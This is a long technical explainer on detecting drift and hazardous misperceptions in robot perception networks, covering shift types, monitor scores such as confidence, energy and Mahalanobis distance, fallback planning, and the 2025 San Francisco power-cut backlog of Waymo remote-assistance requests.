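# Monitoring learned robot perception for drift after deployment, and the limits of automated anomaly detection

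## Learned perception, drift and monitors

Learned perception is the part of a robot's software that uses trained neural networks to turn sensor data into estimates the robot acts on, such as what objects are nearby, how far away they are, which ground is clear and where the robot is. Driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and farm machines depend on it. Engineers train the networks on examples collected before release, but streets, weather, lenses and software keep changing afterwards. Any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is a *distribution shift*, and a shift that develops over time after deployment is *drift*. A *monitor* is software that estimates whether perception is currently trustworthy, without access to the right answer.

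Perception comes early in the chain of control, so its errors can affect every later stage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, perception networks turn the recordings into objects and positions, a planner predicts what may happen next and picks an action, and low-level controllers carry it out. If the second stage misses a pedestrian, a planner that works correctly can still choose a path through the pedestrian. A perception error that could lead to harm if the robot acts on it is called a *hazardous misperception*. Traditional safety monitors offer little protection against such errors because they check the robot's decisions, for instance whether it can brake within the gap to the next obstacle.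 According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), these monitors often use the estimate of the surroundings without checking it.

### Why the errors go unnoticed

Before release, engineers can count a network's mistakes because people have labelled the test images with the right answers, called the *ground truth*. After release, nobody labels the images the robot sees. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes monitoring as a task done without ground truth. If a delivery robot fails to detect a cyclist but happens not to be in the cyclist's way, it logs an ordinary trip. A collision or a worried remote operator will expose only a few errors, and only after a delay.

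A test score from before release is a poor guide to how a network will perform after deployment. Developers usually split one large dataset into a training part and a test part, so both come from the same distribution, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that the result does not carry over in any meaningful way to places and conditions the dataset lacked. The network's own confidence is no better a guide. When a network meets something unfamiliar, it extrapolates the patterns it has learned, and Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) write in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that this usually produces a wrong answer with high confidence. Engineers also have no written specification to check the output against, since the network learned from examples. Even so, Ferreira and colleagues see no alternative to learned perception for some tasks, such as finding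 pedestrians in colour images.

### Three kinds of shift

Training data have a joint distribution over the sensor input *x*, such as a single camera image, and the correct answer *y*. A shift can change different parts of this distribution.

The simplest case is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then flies at night. The correct label for a power line is the same at night, but the model never learned to find one in the dark. Such a shift can make a model fail almost completely. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) describes a test of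 an object detector on clear underwater images and on four increasingly degraded versions. The share of objects it found fell from 51% to 2%. A second network kept about 74% of its accuracy at the worst level, though it had the easier task of naming objects in images already cropped around them.

Under *label shift*, the frequency of each kind of object, p(y), changes, but the way each kind looks, p(x|y), does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that a fixed network's error rates within each class then stay the same. But a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians will still miss ten times as many on a street with ten times as many pedestrians.

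The network's confidence also becomes inaccurate when some classes become more or less common. Suppose a dim shape is ten times more likely to appear in an image when a person is there than when a post is. If people made up 1% of these objects during training, the correct probability of "person" is about 9%. If they now make up 10%, the correct probability for the same image is about 53%, but the network still outputs 9%. The extreme case is a class that was absent from training. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs, so any output it gives is wrong. Lipton and colleagues' method for correcting label shift works only if such cases are ruled out.

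The third kind, *concept shift*, is a change in the meaning of the same input: p(y|x) itself changes. Camera height gives a clean robot example. For a level camera at height H above flat ground, a point on the ground that appears d pixels below the horizon lies at distance

z = f·H / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500 and H = 0.5 metres, a point 50 pixels below the horizon is 5 metres away. Let a worn mounting drop the camera to 0.4 metres, and the same pixel means 4 metres. A network that learned at the old height will go on placing the obstacle a metre too far off, which is the dangerous direction.

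Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, found that one depth-estimating network relied on an obstacle's vertical position in the image, ignored its apparent size, and only partly corrected for the camera's pitch. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, used simulated driving data to train a detector at car height and then moved the camera. Average precision, a score that penalises both missed and spurious detections, fell from 53.8% to 7.2% with the camera 0.76 metres higher and to 9.5% with it 0.70 metres lower. These scores require a close match between the predicted box and the true one. On a looser criterion, average precision fell from about 76% to 41% in both directions, so the detector was still finding many of the objects but putting them in the wrong place. In the lower position it overestimated distances by about half a metre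 on average. These height changes are comparable to the difference between a car and a truck, or a car and a small robot, and a loose bracket would have a smaller effect.

Some kinds of shift are easier to detect without labels than others. Darkness shows in the images. A change in frequencies tends to show in the network's outputs, as when a detector that used to find twenty people an hour finds two hundred. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs and outputs looking as they did before, so a monitor that reads only those cannot detect it. A lowered camera is not quite a pure case, since kerbs and doorways also move in the image. Lipton and colleagues state that detecting and correcting a shift from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

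Shift is also different from failure, since many inputs unlike the training data are harmless and many familiar ones produce errors. A single input unlike the training data is called *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Sinha and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed definition of the term, so the measure of difference has to be stated. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe is outside the car's *operational design domain* (ODD), the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers approved it to operate. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may still misread it because the training set had only a few pictures of it.

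### The world, the sensor and the software

Seasons are the plainest form of drift in the world around a robot. Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026), in *One year in a forest*, drove a robot through a subarctic forest for a year and ran nine positioning and mapping methods on 64 kilometres of data. Temperatures ranged over 60 °C, and snow lay more than a metre deep in the open. The change of season particularly affected methods that used cameras. Laser-based methods could still find the robot's position on a map made in another season, while camera and radar methods were prone to fail, sometimes within a single season. The snow whitened the scene and also raised and tilted the robot, which changed the camera's viewpoint, so a given pixel could show a different part of the scene. Snow is a milder problem on city pavements because people clear it.

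Sensors themselves also change. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing camera-based mapping, simulates cracked glass as well as mud, dust and water droplets on the lens, in steps from 15 to 150 particles. Hodge and colleagues add blurred cameras and mountings that degrade until they vibrate. Distinguishing these faults from weather matters mostly because the remedies differ. Cleaning the lens or using a spare sensor deals with dirt but not with fog.

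A new software release can also cause drift, even if the data stays the same, because the network changes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term *negative flips* for inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If the old network is right on 9,500 of 10,000 labelled images and the new one on 9,600, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the change may consist of 300 images newly right and 200 newly wrong, a negative flip rate of 2%. If most of those 200 images show children against a low sun, the release has introduced a new hazard despite its higher accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies the same effect in language models, so it is not limited to vision. A release can also shift the data indirectly. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that gathers its training data while flying cautiously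 and then flies aggressively with the resulting models, which takes it into situations the data never covered.

These sources tend to produce different patterns across a fleet. A smeared lens affects one robot, snow affects every robot in one town, and a release affects every robot that installs it, starting at installation. The pattern is only a first clue, because a bad batch of camera mountings can look much like a bad release.

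### Onboard monitors and fleet monitors

The *example fleet* is an invented fleet of 100 delivery robots, each working ten hours a day with a camera that takes ten frames a second. That makes 1,000 robot-hours and 36 million frames a day. Its perception system produces one hazardous misperception per 1,000 robot-hours, which averages one a day across the fleet and one every hundred days per robot. This rate was chosen for easy arithmetic and does not come from any operator. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) lists real services of this type, with pavement robots making commercial food deliveries in Los Angeles, Miami and Jersey City.

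An *onboard monitor* runs on the robot and checks whether perception is trustworthy at a given moment. In the arrangement Schotschneider and colleagues survey, it works in parallel with the perception network, reads the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, and raises an alert without altering the network. In the example fleet, it has a tenth of a second before the next frame arrives. An alert triggers a *fallback*, which is what the robot does when perception is not trustworthy. The robot may slow down, stop, ask a person or, as Rahman and colleagues suggest, hand control to a less capable but safer system.

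A *fleet monitor* runs on a server and evaluates a population of robots over days. It alerts engineers, who may clean lenses, withdraw a release, retrain the network or close a district to the robots. Because it has days to work, it can also use some ground truth. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates real-time detection, which has to rely on indirect signals, from offline monitoring, which can measure actual performance using delayed or specially prepared labels. Labels are expensive, so fleet monitors often compare distributions of inputs or outputs instead. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that some of the shifts detected this way do not affect performance.

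Neither monitor can replace the other. If the example fleet's rate doubles to two hazardous misperceptions a day, each frame may look no stranger than before, so the onboard monitor has nothing new to detect. The fleet monitor needs more than a day of data to detect the change, since at the old rate, with independent events, about one day in four would bring two or more by chance. An overturned lorry on one street is an emergency for one robot but would not show up in a daily average over 36 million frames. Those frames also provide far less evidence than 36 million independent samples would, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a robot usually meets only one kind of weather per trip, a correlation that Sinha and colleagues single out as violating the standard assumptions of machine learning.

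### Scores, alarms and the safety case

Most monitors reduce what they measure to one number, the *score*, and raise an alarm when it passes a set value, the *threshold*. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when none of the failures the monitor must catch has happened. A *miss* is such a failure with no alarm in time, so an alarm after the collision counts as a miss. The *detection rate* is the share of these failures that raise an alarm in time. If a high score means trouble, a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and usually more misses. Over 100 days the example fleet has about 100 hazardous misperceptions; if its onboard monitors catch 80 of them in time, the detection rate is 80% and there are 20 misses. If those monitors also raise a false alarm on one frame in a million, the fleet has 36 false alarms a day and about one hazardous misperception. The operator will hear about every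 false alarm but may never hear about most of the 20 misses.

Whether figures like these are good enough is usually argued in a *safety case*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines the term as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Drift can undermine that argument because the environment can change while the document stays the same. Hodge and colleagues therefore want the case to include evidence that the system will remain safe throughout its working life, with monitoring to log anything that would invalidate it. Regulators of road vehicles have taken a similar view. The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, use a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing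 fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists continuous monitoring and reporting of how the vehicles perform after deployment among the manufacturers' duties.

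## Deciding what the monitor must catch and what an alarm triggers

Before choosing a score or a threshold, engineers have to decide which events the monitor must catch. Safety engineers normally derive these from a hazard. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. If the robot has a laser scanner, it can check at every moment that the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds its braking distance. Camera perception offers no such simple rule. A car's emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser signal is not enough to tell the two apart. A camera image contains enough information, but the system has to interpret it with the same trained network whose output is in doubt. Designers therefore tend to monitor for unusual inputs or wrong outputs as a substitute for the hazard itself.

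### Unusual, wrong and dangerous

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that detecting unusual inputs is different from detecting wrong outputs. Brightening the photographs in a standard image-classification test by a factor of two reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would therefore discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

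Wrong outputs are often harmless. A delivery robot that mistakes a litter bin for a bollard will still steer round it. If it mistakes a crouching child for a bollard, it will also steer round, but it may pass too close and will not allow for the child moving. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, build this distinction between harmless and dangerous errors into a monitor for cars. They look for operating conditions in which perception errors lead to hazards no more often than an agreed limit, and accept that some errors will remain.

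Even an output that counts as correct can be dangerous. Detection benchmarks usually accept a predicted box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover together. A box around only the left 60% of a pedestrian passes that test, but a planner that steers close past the box's right edge will hit the pedestrian.

Whether an error is dangerous also depends on the robot's speed and planned path, which the image does not show. A monitor for hazardous misperceptions therefore needs information from the planner, and its designers need to define harm for each situation. Errors of any kind are much easier to count than hazardous ones, which is a large part of why designers find them an appealing target for monitoring.

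### The argument over targets

Guérin and colleagues define the *scope* of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others, a task they call *out-of-model-scope* (OMS) detection. The scope belongs to one particular network, so a software update changes what the monitor must catch even if the streets stay the same. OOD detection depends only on the training data, and here the lack of an agreed definition matters: there is no obvious brightness factor at which a photograph of a cat becomes OOD.

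Researchers tested the limits of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by simulating a perfect detector, which they could do because they knew which images came from the original test set and which came from elsewhere. They ran it on 27 datasets with two network designs. On images of unfamiliar kinds of object, the perfect detector typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest were on familiar images. It did worse on images with altered brightness or blur, and on images deliberately altered to fool the network. The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that the best at spotting unusual inputs were not always the best at spotting errors.

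These were small classification datasets rather than robot recordings, and the 93% depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of them. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones, it makes 600 errors, and the same detector catches 17%. A robot on its usual round sees a mix closer to the second, so the published figure probably overstates the share of errors that OOD detection would catch there.

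The usual reply is that nobody can list every error in advance. Engineers can collect examples of missed cyclists and misread signs and measure how many a monitor catches, but they still won't know how it will respond when a lens fails in a way no dataset contains. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data can be built without a list of failures.

Guérin and colleagues have a partial answer. The monitors they tested also learn from the training data alone, without examples of failure. When misclassified images were left out of that data, one monitor caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%. Engineers need known errors only to evaluate the monitor, and the paper recommends including OOD images in that evaluation. But the choice of errors still matters there, because a measured detection rate holds only for the kinds of error in the test. Ferreira and colleagues, who include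 several of the same researchers, therefore want engineers to test a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests both positions in a study of aircraft landing. It divides monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is in its approved operating conditions, often with sensors other than the camera. An OOD monitor compares the image with the training images before the network processes it. An OMS monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or outputs. By this definition, many published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors, because they use the network's internal values.

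The researchers trained a small object detector to find runways, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They then built one simple monitor of each type:

- The ODD monitor checked that the aircraft was within a cone-shaped approach path, at most three nautical miles out, with its roll, pitch and yaw inside set limits.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme by the standard of the training images.
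- The OMS monitor stored the ranges of values in the network's last layer during correct detections, and rejected detections outside those ranges.

Without monitors, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images. With all three monitors, unflagged errors fell to 10.5% of images, but the monitors also rejected correct results on 31.1% of images. The following table converts the results into shares of each group.

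| Monitor | All images rejected | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. On this test, the ODD and OOD monitors did about as well as chance and the OMS monitor did nearly twice as well, which supports Guérin and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, because an aircraft outside its approved approach should not rely on the detector even when the detector is right.

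The ranking reversed when the researchers corrupted the images with noise, fog, blur and extra brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these failures, while the OMS monitor caught about one in seventeen. One likely reason is that the OMS monitor has no detection to check when the network finds no runway. The OMS monitor had learned only from clean images and missed almost all the failures under heavy noise, which is the best evidence here for the reply about unknown errors.

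The OOD monitor caught every failure in heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. In the thickest fog it rejected about 95% of images, although the detector was still right on 71%. It caught only about 15% of the errors under medium "frosted" blur, which hardly affected the four properties it measured. So how well an input monitor works also depends on which properties its designers chose to measure. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

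For a fleet of delivery robots, this evidence favours using input checks to guard against conditions nobody foresaw, alongside a monitor that detects perception errors. The operator should judge both by how many hazardous misperceptions they catch.

### The time budget

An alarm must come early enough for the robot to act on it. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. If an obstacle becomes visible at distance d, the time available before braking must start is

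t = (d − v²/2a) / v.

A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres to stop. If an obstacle becomes visible at 40 metres, the vehicle can travel another 17.5 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, before it must start braking. In that time the camera must record the obstacle, the network and the monitor must process the images, the software must choose a response and the brakes must engage. A camera that takes ten frames a second supplies about eleven frames in that time.

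Modest changes in conditions can use up the whole time budget. If a wet road cuts braking to 3 m/s², stopping takes 37.5 metres and leaves 0.17 seconds. If a dirty lens reduces the visible distance to 30 metres on a dry road, half a second is left. At 20 m/s on a dry road with a clean lens, no time is left. Slowing down restores the margin. At 10 m/s on the wet road, the vehicle has 2.3 seconds. A lower speed is therefore a useful response to mild doubt about perception, well before there is reason to stop.

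Published monitors use a noticeable part of the time available. *RoboMonitor* (2026), which tracks a robot's progress through a task, needs 180 to 200 milliseconds for each set of observations, so it could run about six times in 1.2 seconds but could not finish once in 0.17 seconds. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a walking robot will fall. The paper reports that under the most severe disturbances, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a confident prediction and the torso hitting the ground, so some warnings must have been shorter.

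Switching to the fallback takes time as well, so *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) bases the alarm on the state the robot will be in when the switch is complete. If a car at 15 m/s needs 0.3 seconds to hand control to its fallback software, it travels 4.5 metres during the switch, and an alarm based only on its current position will come too late.

### Fallbacks and escape plans

A timely alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works. In trials on a real robot, *RoboMonitor* detected 15 of 18 failures (83%), and the robot recovered from 13 (72%).

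Many designs put the possible responses in order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no acceptable action first brakes to a stop. If that is not enough, it reverses to the last position where it had one. Next it searches for a new plan, considering more options over a shorter period. Finally it asks a person to take control and saves its observations for engineers to study. The paper treats the frequency of each response as a main result, on the grounds that a robot that stays safe by constantly stopping is not useful.

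That design assumes that stopping is always safe, which is not true for a drone in the air, a car in a traffic lane or a delivery robot halfway across a road. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that looks for alternatives to stopping. During normal operation, models trained on images and text turn a general fallback strategy into specific places the robot could go, and identify areas it should avoid. Because this slow reasoning is done in advance, a fast planner can produce a route when something goes wrong. However, the robot may find those places using the same camera that is about to fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one fault in sensing, modelling or timing can defeat both a safety check and its fallback.

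Some systems avoid unsafe states by calculating which states the robot could reach a moment later. Hodge and colleagues describe one that hands control to a safety controller if any of those states is unsafe. The calculation needs to start from the robot's true state, which may be unknown once perception has failed.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, plan for that loss in advance. Model predictive control (MPC) is a method in which a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version always keeps a second plan that leads to safety without learned perception. It relies on a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe using only measurements that still work, such as speed and orientation. For a drone, this could mean standing motionless in a field. The controller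 repeats four steps:

1. It reads the perception network's estimate of the robot's state and the monitor's score.
2. If there is no alarm, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, and must stay safe for every expected disturbance and every perception error up to an agreed size.
3. It makes both plans begin with the same action, carries out that action and returns to step 1.
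4. If there is an alarm, it ignores the new estimate and follows the rest of the previous fallback plan. It then stays in the recovery set.

The shared first action matters because the robot has already taken it by the time the next score arrives. The fallback plan starts with the same action, so the robot can still follow the rest of that plan.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan to reach the far side without vision. A version that looked for an escape only after its vision failed came down on the road. The drone had a perfect monitor, so the result shows the value of planning ahead but does not test detection.

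The safety proof holds only if the remaining sensors stay accurate, disturbances such as wind stay within known limits, and the robot starts from a state with a valid fallback. It also requires a good model of the robot's motion and a recovery set that is in fact safe. A delivery robot standing on a wide pavement may meet these conditions, but one on a crossing does not, because no reasonable limit covers what approaching drivers might do.

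The monitor must also raise an alarm no later than the first perception error above the agreed size. Permitting larger errors makes the robot move more cautiously, while permitting only smaller ones causes more fallbacks. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on recorded failures. With 99 failures and a chosen risk of 5%, their formula gives the monitor at most a 6% chance of missing a failure when one occurs. This limit holds if conditions match those of the recordings. If conditions have changed, the limit rises by an amount that nobody can determine without further assumptions, so drift weakens this guarantee too.

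### Human help as a queue

Many fallbacks end by asking a person for help. Suppose one operator receives ten alarms an hour and each takes two minutes, which fills a third of the operator's time. If the alarms arrive independently at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of half a minute. That is already far longer than the car's 1.2 seconds, so the robot must reach a safe state by itself before it asks for help.

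If sixty alarms arrive at once, the same operator needs two hours to clear them, and the average robot waits 59 minutes. Alarms with a common cause, such as snow or a new software release, arrive together. When each robot in the example fleet asks for help once an hour, the requests create 200 minutes of work an hour, which five operators can handle with a third of their time to spare. If snow makes all 100 robots ask at once, the five operators need 40 minutes to answer them. If the robots then keep asking twice an hour, the operators can answer only 150 of the 200 hourly requests, and the backlog grows by 50 an hour until somebody withdraws robots or changes the rule that makes them ask.

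### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

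Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator a timeline, which reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

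SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with vehicles. It also reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. Emergency workers who tried to have cars moved also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

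Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports that view on perception, since the cars recognised most of the dark signals. But waiting in the road until a person answers is also part of the design. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith uses the event to argue for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue.

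Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having no power. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a company director told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars that receive this information no longer need to ask for help at dark signals. This removes the cause of the backlog, but also a human check at junctions where traffic is likely to be disorderly, so safety there depends more on the car's own perception. SFCTA reports that at the same hearing Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, which outsiders would need to estimate how long the queue could become in another emergency.

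## Scores taken from the perception network

The perception network computes many values that could serve as a monitor's score in the course of its normal work. An image classifier is the simplest case. Its layers turn the image x into a list of numbers z, the *features*, which summarise what the image contains. There are often 500 to 2,000 of them. A last layer turns the features into one number per class, the *logits* f₁ to f_K. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

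p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

Engineers can copy any of these values with a *hook*, a few lines of code that run whenever a chosen layer finishes computing. A monitor that uses features needs access to the network's internal layers, while one that uses only the outputs also works with a supplier's sealed network. In the formulas below, a high score always indicates a problem, so some scores have the opposite sign from the original papers.

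### Confidence and energy

The oldest score in common use is the network's lack of confidence in its own answer:

s = 1 − max p_k.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as a baseline for better methods to beat. On a standard set of small photographs, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 93% of the time. This statistic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and guessing gives 50%. The score was useful for ranking answers, but the network's probabilities were not reliable estimates of its chance of being right. Its confidence averaged 80% on wrong answers, and the confidence of a network for reading digits averaged 91% on random noise.

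The score takes almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed the probabilities. Engineers would normally start with it, and it may be the only score available to them if a supplier exposes only the final outputs. It is well suited to detecting confusion between familiar classes, such as a post and a person in poor light.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 2 give the first class a probability of 99.97%, and so do logits of 1 and −7, although the network responded much more strongly in the first case. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information by using the *energy*:

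E = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

The energy is about −10 in the first case and −1 in the second. Training raises the logit of the correct class, so familiar inputs usually have low energy. In one comparison, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1. With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, softmax confidence missed 51% of the unfamiliar images across six sets, and energy missed 33%.

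Energy is the better choice when the logits are available and the main worry is unfamiliar objects. It is worse at detecting ambiguous inputs. For example, two logits of 10 give an energy of −10.7, which looks normal even though the network rates the two classes as equally likely. Both scores take very little compute, so an engineer can keep both.

### Distance from the training data

Other scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features μ_c of each class, and one covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

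M = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

If the features are uncorrelated, this means measuring how many standard deviations each feature is from its class average, squaring those numbers and adding them up.

Confidence and distance can give different results. Suppose a network uses two features, z₁ and z₂, to classify objects as posts or people. In training, posts centre on (−2, 0) and people on (2, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The logit for "post" is −z₁ and the logit for "person" is z₁, so z₂ has no effect on the answer. The robot then meets an ordinary post, a dim shape at dusk, and a person in a rain cape. The training images included no rain capes.

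| Input | Features | Answer | Confidence | Energy | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post | (−2, 1) | post | 98% | −2.02 | 1 |
| Dim shape | (−0.5, 0) | post | 73% | −0.81 | 2.25 |
| Person in a cape | (−2, 5) | post | 98% | −2.02 | 25 |

For the person in the cape, the logits are 2 and −2, so the confidence is e² / (e² + e⁻²) = 7.39 / 7.52, or 98%. The features match the average post in the first position and differ by 5 in the second, so M = 0² + 5² = 25. A monitor that flags confidence below 80% would catch only the dim shape, and one that flags M above 9 would catch only the person in the cape. Energy cannot distinguish the person in the cape from the ordinary post, because their logits are identical.

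The distance also depends on how varied the training images were. If the second feature had a standard deviation of 5 in training, the person in the cape would have an M of just 1.

Mahalanobis distance needs little memory because it stores only one average per class and one matrix, which takes about 17 megabytes for 2,048 features. Its computing time grows with the number of classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, timed several scores on a classifier with 1,000 classes. Processing an image took 7.0 milliseconds with softmax or energy and 35.8 with Mahalanobis distance. A delivery robot with ten classes would need a hundredth as many comparisons. With 5% of familiar images again flagged, Mahalanobis distance also missed 87% of unfamiliar images in that test, against 67% for softmax. The method assumes that each class forms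 a bell-shaped cloud, but the features of a smaller classifier that Sun and colleagues tested did not fit that shape. Mahalanobis distance makes most sense for a robot with few, compact classes and little memory.

Sun and colleagues' own method drops the assumption. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest neighbour among them:

s = ‖z − z₍k₎‖,

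after scaling every feature list to length one. The scaling matters a great deal, because familiar images tend to have longer feature lists, which makes them look far apart. It cut the share of unfamiliar images missed by about 61 percentage points. It also discards information. In the worked example, the dim shape at (−0.5, 0) scales to (−1, 0), exactly where the centre of the posts ends up, so its ambiguity disappears.

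The method took 10.3 milliseconds per image with every training image stored, and 7.0 milliseconds with a random 1% stored, at about the same accuracy. The saving in memory is larger. At four bytes per number, a million lists of 2,048 features take up about 8 gigabytes, and 1% of them take up about 80 megabytes. Nearest-neighbour distance is a good choice when the training data are too varied for one average per class. If engineers have checked that perception works in a new district, they can also add features from that district without retraining anything.

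*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this method on a robot arm reaching for a door handle. The features came from a separate vision network adapted using 3,700 images of normal operation. On 467 new frames, the monitor caught 82% of the 96 abnormal ones, and 74% of its alarms were correct, so it raised false alarms on about 28 of the 371 normal frames. During operation, blur from the arm's movement caused some false alarms, and the monitor missed a collision with the handle. It ran at 15 frames a second on a laptop with a graphics card, which is fast enough for the example fleet's cameras. But at the same false-alarm rate, that fleet would have 2.7 million false alarms a day.

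No score is consistently the best. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) compares them on classifiers that each handle one specialised kind of image. On food images, energy scores 87 out of 100 and Mahalanobis distance scores 86. On images of rubbish, energy scores 84 and Mahalanobis distance scores 93. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that scores added to a finished network often stop improving when the new objects resemble known classes, as an electric scooter resembles a bicycle. *SABRE* (2026) questions the common assumption that a score that does well on a benchmark will do as well after deployment.

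### Ensembles, reconstruction and activation ranges

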